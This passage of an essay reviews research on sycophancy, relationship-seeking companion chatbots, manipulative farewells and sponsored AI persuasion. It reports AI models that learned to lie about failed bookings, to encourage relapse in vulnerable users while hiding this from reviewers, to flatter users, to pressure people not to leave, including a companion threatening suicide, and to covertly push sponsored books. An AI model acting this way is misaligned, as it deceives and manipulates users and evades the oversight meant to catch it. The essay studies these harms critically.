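| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| All versions, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Often leaves the system doing nothing |

Even following the user's starting judgement can lead to an outcome he would hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he detests being a poet once he becomes one.

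Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe influence most people would welcome, so the numbers in Bob's case don't show that the influence is bad. The numbers could be the same if Bob were a boy who hated reading and came to like novels instead of conspiracy theories, which is a version of Hayek's reply to Galbraith. The endorsement test doesn't settle the question either, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. To object to it, we have to decide that the earlier Bob's view counts for more, or look at whether his new interest does him any good.

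### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such strategies by itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. Before this experiment, the model had already been through safety training, and it behaved well at the start in nearly all the settings.

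The model's behavior changed within a few rounds of training. When simulated users said they were tempted to return to drugs or violence and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a flight booking failed because of a technical error hidden from the user, the model learned to report success or to raise doubts about travelling in that weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it.

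The smoking case is closest to Bob's, because the model gains by changing the mood of the person who rates it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In the drug case, the model mostly exploits a weakness the user already has.

Manipulation appeared even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded it. Suppose two users in 100 want encouragement to relapse and the other 98 would give it a thumbs-down. A model that encourages nobody pleases 98 users, but one that encourages only the two who want it pleases all 100, so training favours telling them apart. In the experiment, the model picked out the vulnerable users from details of their background and gave everyone else sound advice, so a company reading a random sample of its conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

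Williams and colleagues tried the obvious repairs, which worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking case the model stopped lying and talked users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

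These experiments used simulated users, conversations of one or two turns, and models much smaller than those behind today's leading assistants. The ratings measured users' approval, not whether they would keep using the assistant. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often real users would reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

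OpenAI soon had a milder case with real users. Between 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI said the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

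In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer explanation on 2 May said the update had introduced a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

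Before release, the update had done well on OpenAI's automatic checks, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried the update had liked it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because the company changed several things at once, nobody outside it can say how much the new ratings contributed. The update was in use for only a few days, so the episode doesn't show that flattery keeps people coming back. It does show a company making a flattering product by accident and then releasing it because users approved, a risk Williams and colleagues had described six months earlier.

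Some users also noticed the problem, which suggests that flattery can go too far even for the people being flattered. Yet Anderson and colleagues note that users complained again when a later model seemed cold. A company that responds to both complaints may settle on the most flattery that users can enjoy without noticing it.

### What flattery does to people

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from everything else that changes in an update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how common flattery is. Across requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done, 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One set of 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of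 these posters was, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other half got one that was more likely to disagree.

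After the live chat, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale, 25 per cent above the other group. They were about half a point, or 10 per cent, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Neither a warmer style nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to either result.

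People also trusted the chatbot that flattered them more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that people rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. If a company trains a chatbot on such ratings, it will reinforce the flattery that made people less willing to apologise.

The live chats have two limitations. Every participant talked to one of the two chatbots, so the difference could be partly because the disagreeable one made people doubt themselves. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel they had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence on this point because outsiders had already judged the person to be wrong.

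Participants also reported only their intentions, and only after a single session. The next section covers a four-week trial of AI models that behave as if they want a bond with the user. That trial is a better guide to whether a wish to return lasts.

Cheng and colleagues also did not ask whether people would still want the flattering chatbot after learning that it was built to agree with them. The Reddit discussions studied by Noshin and colleagues suggest that users would be divided. Some users were irritated by constant praise, tested the model with deliberately bad ideas, or wrote instructions to make it more critical. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, knew that the model was affirming them and wanted it to. If people in the first group liked the flattering version, that preference would fail the endorsement test. The second group's preference seems to pass,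 although the habit may still harm them.

### Training against flattery

Companies also have reasons to reduce sycophancy. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code will soon look for another one, and a scandal costs more than a few extra messages bring in. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to train the model away from flattery, test for it before each release, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when users rated the model well. These promises count against the idea that AI companies simply maximise whatever users respond to.

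Measurements from 2026 show that a good deal of sycophancy remained in the models tested. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were someone other than the user, then sent it the same post as a message from the user. They counted criticism as withheld if the model criticised the narrator in the first case but not in the second.

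Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld the smallest share of its criticisms, 27.7 per cent, and Llama 3.3 the largest, 46.3 per cent. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the rollback, withheld 40.6 per cent, more than the version of GPT-4o in the same test. Claude also judged the narrator to be wrong more often than GPT-5 did, in 94 per cent of posts compared with 71.5 per cent. Combining these figures gives the share of all posts in which the model told the user that the narrator was wrong, about 68 per cent for Claude and about 43 per cent for GPT-5.

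Most of the models withheld more criticism when they had information about how the user had been feeling, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Often the models avoided giving a verdict rather than openly taking the user's side.

Some of this may be tact, because the first prompt asked for comments on what the narrator did, while the second shared the post without asking for a judgement. A considerate friend might also wait to be asked. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Without earlier results from the same test, we can't tell whether companies' efforts have reduced sycophancy. But the gap between Claude and Llama suggests that sycophancy varies a good deal with how a company builds its model.

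Anderson and colleagues want companies to go further and offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and the company would measure results such as regret and progress towards goals. OpenAI similarly promised in 2025 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

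Carroll and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how that could go wrong. A woman called Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but content. In a survey at the end, she would say she was satisfied, so the company would discover what had happened only if it had also recorded what she wanted at the start.

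## Whether AI companions create a desire for themselves

People who already crave company are more likely to download a companion app, so a survey of its users can't show whether the app created their desire to use it. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and see whether they then want more of it. Two teams have done this. One varied how friendly a chatbot was over four weeks, and the other varied how a chatbot replied when people tried to leave.

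### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied relationship-seeking AI in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). These models behave as if they want a personal bond with the user. They joke, confide in the user, and claim to have feelings and a past.

They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out a reply, and some patterns in those numbers go with traits such as warmth. A steering vector is an extra list of numbers that researchers add partway through the process to push the reply towards a trait. The team made theirs in three steps:

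1. Language models wrote thousands of pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one.
2. An algorithm searched for a vector that made the first kind of reply more likely when added and the second kind more likely when subtracted.
3. The researchers multiplied the vector by a chosen dose and added it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

The researchers steered the model at five doses: −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0 (unchanged), +0.5 and +1 (warmest). They didn't use a written instruction to be friendly, though it would have been simpler, because users can persuade a model to drop an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a chat, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

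However, the vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On standard tests, the sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but some of the effects it found may still come from flattery.

### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Each participant talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional lives and half debated government policy. A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later.

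The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | no clear difference |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

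Within a month, warm models lost most of their lead in ratings of how engaging they were. Slightly more than half of that change came from people growing to like the cold versions, and ratings of the warm versions fell by only about three points. Companies that train on ratings of single conversations, as many do, would still overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model in the long run.

Sadness at the end of each week rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with warmer models, even as people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking. A single session had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. The comparison between single and repeated use is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

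The extra warmth brought no lasting benefit. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04, small enough to be chance. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed their emotional lives finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy.

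Engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. A company that adjusted its model by watching users' reactions would therefore tend to settle near the level of warmth that produces the most attachment. Many companies may have been moving toward that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unchanged Llama model to the peak.

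### Wanting it more and liking it less

Averages can hide people who react badly, so the researchers also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell over the month. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of the week, and liking by combining the likeability and engagingness ratings.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

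Kirk and colleagues describe the 23 per cent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But a group of this size would appear even if changes in wanting and liking were unrelated. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so 28 per cent would be in both groups by chance. The actual figure is lower because wanting and liking usually moved together, as they do with most things people enjoy. The sorting also ignored the size of each change, so someone whose liking fell by one point counted the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot.

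The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the dependency pattern. Together with the paper's odds ratio, this implies that about 25 per cent of people using a warm version showed the pattern, compared with about 21 per cent using a cold one. Most of the people who showed it with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

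Even that difference is borderline. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a test for an increase only, and would be about 0.05 in a test for a change in either direction. The evidence is firmer when people who discussed their feelings with a warm model are compared with people who debated policy with a cold one. The first group had one extra case for every 11 people. This comparison is closer to how people use companions, but it combines the effect of the model's manner with the effect of the subject, which users normally choose.

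### Does sadness mean wanting?

The study measured wanting by whether participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", but people can be sad that something is over without craving more of it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid task. Everyone was paid on the same terms, so losing the paid task can't explain the six-point gap between the warm and cold versions, but it may explain some of the rise over time. Because the study set the number and length of the sessions, participants also couldn't show that they wanted more by coming back more often.

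The study's one test of behaviour came at the end, when the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44 per cent did it. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version but also relatively high for the coldest, so warm and cold versions did not differ on average. The evidence that warmth increases wanting therefore comes mainly from what people said about their feelings and plans.

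In another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether people kept using a companion once they were no longer paid to. They assigned 183 Americans to either talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 respondents in the Replika group (22 per cent) were still using Replika, while 40 of the 65 in the word game group (62 per cent) were still playing.

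Fewer Replika users stayed than we would expect if the app reliably created a desire for itself. The trial did find a possible sign of a more general want. After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word game group, but the difference had disappeared by the third week.

A longer follow-up found no lasting effect either. In 2024, researchers asked 89 people to discuss social and emotional matters with an AI assistant for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the AI but not more dependent on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of these people a year later. The two groups did not differ reliably in dependence, difficulty controlling their use, or use of AI for company. With so few people, the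 study could have missed a moderate effect. But the people with the strongest motives for using AI before the experiment mostly still had the strongest motives 14 months later, which suggests that much of the desire comes from the person.

None of these trials selected participants for wanting a companion. People who choose one may respond more strongly, though many also stop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of those 439, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all.

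### What companions reply to a goodbye

A companion can also try to make the user want to keep chatting when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when someone says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times for each app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to prolong the chat.

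| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers added as a contrast, lowers the average to 31 per cent. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. Its lower rate would be expected if the need for revenue encourages manipulation, but Flourish also has a different purpose from the other apps.

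The ranking of the other five apps doesn't fit a simple explanation based on profit. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among them, although its developers had openly selected replies that kept people typing. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative replies come from training, from instructions, or from neither. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be possessive by design. A user who chooses a possessive character might be disappointed if it said goodbye without protest.

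A character can still let someone leave without breaking the fiction. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for companions, includes a scene in which a tired customer tells a bartender named Jordan that he wants to pay and walk home. The model playing Jordan promises him "Just the tab" and no lecture.

Companies can use these replies only when people say goodbye, and most people just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, 11 to 23 per cent contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the data over half of the longest ones had one.

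### Why people stay

To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 Americans talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

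| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell. The promise of "one more thing" had the largest effect, with an average of 3.6 further messages compared with 0.23 after the friendly farewell. The paper's claim that manipulation can raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone writes after an ordinary farewell. The gain in time was 82 seconds. People also had to reply to find out what Jessie wanted to tell them, which accounts for some of the extra messages.

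Participants' ratings of their feelings afterwards suggest that they did not stay out of enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply worked through curiosity. The other replies worked partly through anger, which led people to write more but not to stay longer. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. One person answered Jessie's pleading with "You take care of yourself too".

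A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the curiosity hook with a neutral farewell. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a bond. People who got the hook were more curious than those who got the neutral farewell, but expected no more enjoyment from carrying on.

Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit, while the curiosity hook had no detectable effect on their plans. A company that measured these effects would drop the begging and grabbing and keep the hook, but the companies behind these apps don't seem to have done this. The complaint about leaving too soon was the most common manipulative reply, at about a third of the total, yet it was one of the least effective. The curiosity hook made up only about 16 per cent. This suggests that many of these replies are by-products of how the companions talk,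 and that a company that set out to optimise them could make them considerably more effective.

### Users who are already attached

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a pleading companion is harder to leave for someone already attached to it. Leaving would mean both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. The experiments with Jessie don't so far support the second reason. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, and begging kept people for less time than any other manipulative reply. But users had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and people rarely feel guilty about leaving a stranger. De Freitas presents the stronger effect on attached users as an untested prediction.

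Such users exist. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except family members. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who were between 18 and 25 when they began romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed people to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited through online forums and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common this behavior is. But they show that the kinds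 of replies found in the app tests also occur in long relationships, where they can be much more extreme.

Researchers have also begun testing general-purpose assistants for similar behavior. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks for cliffhangers, appeals to guilt about the user's absence, and unfinished topics that give the user a reason to return. Its list also includes "Feel free to reach out anytime", so an assistant could fail for being polite.

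A companion might also create demand without any of these tactics. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study in which lonely people turned to chatbots and then tended to become lonelier. If the chatbots caused the extra loneliness, they would work like the demons in Galbraith's example, which grow stronger as the man tries to satisfy them.

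### Are these wants manufactured?

Many people who stayed with the chatbot Jessie had no new want. Those who kept repeating that they were leaving still wanted to go, and were being polite or arguing. Jessie was only obstructing them. The clearest new want is the wish to hear the "one more thing" mentioned in Jessie's reply. Finding out may be satisfying, but only as relief from a curiosity that Jessie caused, so this want counts as manufactured unless Jessie has something worth hearing.

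The curiosity hook may also fail the endorsement test. People who read the exchange rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. But they were no more inclined to quit the app, and nobody asked the people who had stayed whether they minded. The hook manufactures a want that lasts only about a minute and a half. It matters more if an app can repeat it every evening, but the experiments tried it only once on each person.

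The wish for AI companionship in the British trial lasts longer but is harder to classify. Researchers took the seller's role and assigned the versions at random, so they can attribute the extra 5.8 points of interest to the model's design. That increase is a small part of the whole, since average sadness at the end of the week was in the 40s out of 100, and most of it would have occurred with a cold model too.

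There is no direct evidence on whether people would endorse this wish. The researchers explained the study's purpose to everyone at the end, and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed taking part. But the paper doesn't report whether people still wanted an AI companion once they knew that someone had turned up its warmth, which would have been easy to ask and useful to know.

The evidence is mixed on whether people get the pleasure they expect when they satisfy the wish. Warm models did not improve emotional or social health, and the lift in mood faded. But people still found them slightly more engaging than cold ones after 20 sessions, and for nearly half of all participants, liking and wanting grew together. For those people, a wish to continue looks like an ordinary taste. Warm models also led about four more people in every hundred to want more of something they were enjoying less, and their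 wish is a better candidate for a manufactured want.

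## Whether AI assistants make people buy and borrow more

The fourth link in the affluenza account is the claim that people buy and borrow more than they otherwise would. This involves larger sums than wanting another chat, which takes little from the user beyond time and perhaps a subscription fee. People now ask chatbots about hotels, books and running watches, so a company could in principle use one to raise spending on almost anything. Researchers have measured how well chatbots sell, but mostly by counting what people choose in one experiment or buy from one shop. They can't tell from those counts whether people spent more overall or only shifted their spending from other shops, unless they also track purchases at those shops.

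### Steering readers to a sponsored book

The clearest evidence of redirected demand comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers selected about a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the rest.

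Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

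| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
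| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Moving from search to chat made no clear difference to the share of people who picked one, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but sales were more closely linked to how they described the others. They attached caveats to rival books, or described them so flatly that a reader had little reason to want them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare. The study didn't assign these tactics to the chatbots, so it can't prove that underselling the alternatives caused the sales. For example, undecided readers may have prompted more caveats and also been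 easier to persuade.

Only 22 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels said they had seen any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. The accuracy figures in the table are low mainly because everyone who reported no bias scored zero.

When the chatbot tried to persuade people, 61 out of every 100 chose a sponsored book instead of 22, and 39 fewer chose one of the other books. The total stayed at 100 because everyone had to choose exactly one book, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbot made people want more books or fewer.

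One part of the experiment comes closer to measuring added demand, because participants could swap their chosen book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between versions, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatting would raise the share. With about 400 people in each version, they could have missed a difference of six or seven percentage points. Still, the persuasion that moved 39 people in 100 to a different book evidently didn't make many more people want a book.

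Most participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot nearly everyone took $2 when the researchers offered it. Few would have paid full price, so the 61 per cent isn't a sales rate.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the versions with persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now swapped. This is close to the endorsement test for a manufactured want, and most of the choices passed. The share also fell by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only put sponsored books first, so persuasion may account for only about 2 of the 5 points.

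OpenAI says advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers, so its current advertisements are more like the placement version than the persuasive ones. The experiment indicates how much an advertiser might pay a company to drop that rule.

### Labels, warnings and leading questions

Labels had little effect on what people chose. With labels, 55.5 per cent of participants still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without them, and the two groups took part about three weeks apart. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are also consistent with a true reduction of up to 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the label told people that the book was sponsored but did not make them see the chatbot's arguments as advertising.

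An experiment on political persuasion supports this idea. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes how 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

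| Notice | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People knew they were talking to a chatbot with or without the AI label. At least 98 per cent of every group said so afterwards, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. On this evidence, that rule alone will do little to weaken a chatbot's influence.

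Revealing the instructions halved the effect. It also made people think worse of the campaign and favour stronger penalties for it, so a company has good reason not to publish such a notice unless the law requires it. We don't know whether the notice would work as well in a shop. Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, though without quoting its instructions, and the warning had no clear effect. One possible reason is that people resent a campaign trying to change their politics more than a sponsor suggesting a book.

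Warnings about flattery also change people's opinion of a chatbot more than its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, a plain AI notice didn't change how they saw a sycophantic chatbot. Notices that mentioned the sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to return, but didn't reduce its influence.

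A label on a product also can't show how a sponsor influenced the assistant's questions. Suppose a sponsor's suitcase is lighter than a rival's but weaker. If the assistant asks only whether the traveller cares about weight, the traveller will say yes and the assistant will recommend the sponsor's case, even if the traveller cares more about strength. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated this with a separate recommender that wasn't told which product was sponsored. When the assistant was instructed to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out the rival's, the recommender picked the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often than after a neutral question. The simulated shoppers ended up with products that suited them slightly less well.

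A milder commercial instruction made no difference, and the test covered only 40 cases with simulated shoppers and one language model. The test suggests that keeping sponsors out of the ranking is not enough if they can influence the conversation before it.

### From the chat to the shop

Outside the laboratory, some people look up the products an assistant names. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants to their later browsing at 20 large retailers. Among people who hadn't visited a given retailer in the past week, 2.07 per cent opened the page for a specific product there within a day of an assistant naming it, compared with 0.02 per cent in the same people's earlier weeks.

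To check whether these people would have looked at a popular product anyway, Iannelli and Ai took the days when someone opened any product page at the shop. On 44 per cent of those days, the person saw a product from the answer the assistant had given them. When they substituted an answer that someone else had received to a similar request, the match fell to 1.5 per cent. The assistant's choice of product therefore seems to matter a good deal for the minority who go on to look.

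People also went on to open pages for products the assistant hadn't named. They did this after 1.4% of answers in ordinary weeks and after 2.6% to 3.5% following a recommendation. The increase might reflect added demand, but most of them probably weren't shopping for that kind of product in the ordinary weeks, and someone who needs a watch will look at several with or without a chatbot.

The same difficulty affects evidence about brands. Iannelli and Ai found in *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) that when an assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, the share who searched for the brand in the next week rose by 4.4 points. Searches for rival brands that the answer left out rose by only 0.6 points. The extra interest could be an addition, since searches for rivals did not fall. It could also have come partly at the rivals' expense, because a person shopping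 for a watch would normally look up several brands, and the rivals may have missed some of those searches.

Neither study observed purchases. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that assistants influence shoppers and does not disclose how many people are in its panel.

Early sales through ChatGPT's links to online shops were tiny. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) examined 973 shops in the year after ChatGPT began linking to them in August 2024. Visitors who arrived through those links spent about $7 million of the $20.6 billion total, or $1 in every $3,000. They were less likely to buy than visitors from any other source except paid advertisements on social media.

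Counting clicks on an assistant's links misses most of its influence. Iannelli and Ai found that only 11 in 100 visits after a recommendation came through the assistant's link, because many people search for the product's name instead. Multiplying the $7 million by nine to allow for this still gives only about 0.3 per cent of the shops' revenue. These figures end in the summer of 2025, before ChatGPT had advertisements, and ChatGPT's share of revenue must have grown since.

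### Selling more at one shop

An online retailer can observe sales directly. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, describe seven field experiments at a large online marketplace that sells goods across borders. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company gave randomly chosen customers a new tool built on generative AI and kept its usual practice for the rest. One experiment compared products instead of customers. Two of the researchers were consultants to the company and a third worked for it. They had detailed sales data for five of the tools:

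| AI tool | Size of experiment | Change in sales | Change in share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Better translation of search requests | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | 13.7 million customers | no clear change | +3.0% |
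| Titles for Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | no clear change | no clear change |

Sales rose because more people bought something. None of the tools clearly changed how much each buyer spent.

The 16.3 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because customers in the comparison group got an automatic reply saying that no service was available, and some presumably gave up for that reason. In a further test, the company compared human staff with a chatbot that could pass difficult questions to staff. Customers with the chatbot spent 11.5 per cent more, but the result was borderline, because there would be a 5 to 10 per cent chance of seeing a gap that large if the two services were equally good. The chatbot on its own did about as well as the staff.

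Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the tools together added about $5 a year in sales per customer, more than four fifths of it from search and the pre-sale chatbot. They assume that a typical customer uses the chatbot every two months, and that better translation helps everyone as much as it helped people searching in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages the site had served badly. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Even if all $5 were new spending, it would be less than the average price of a book in the Princeton experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

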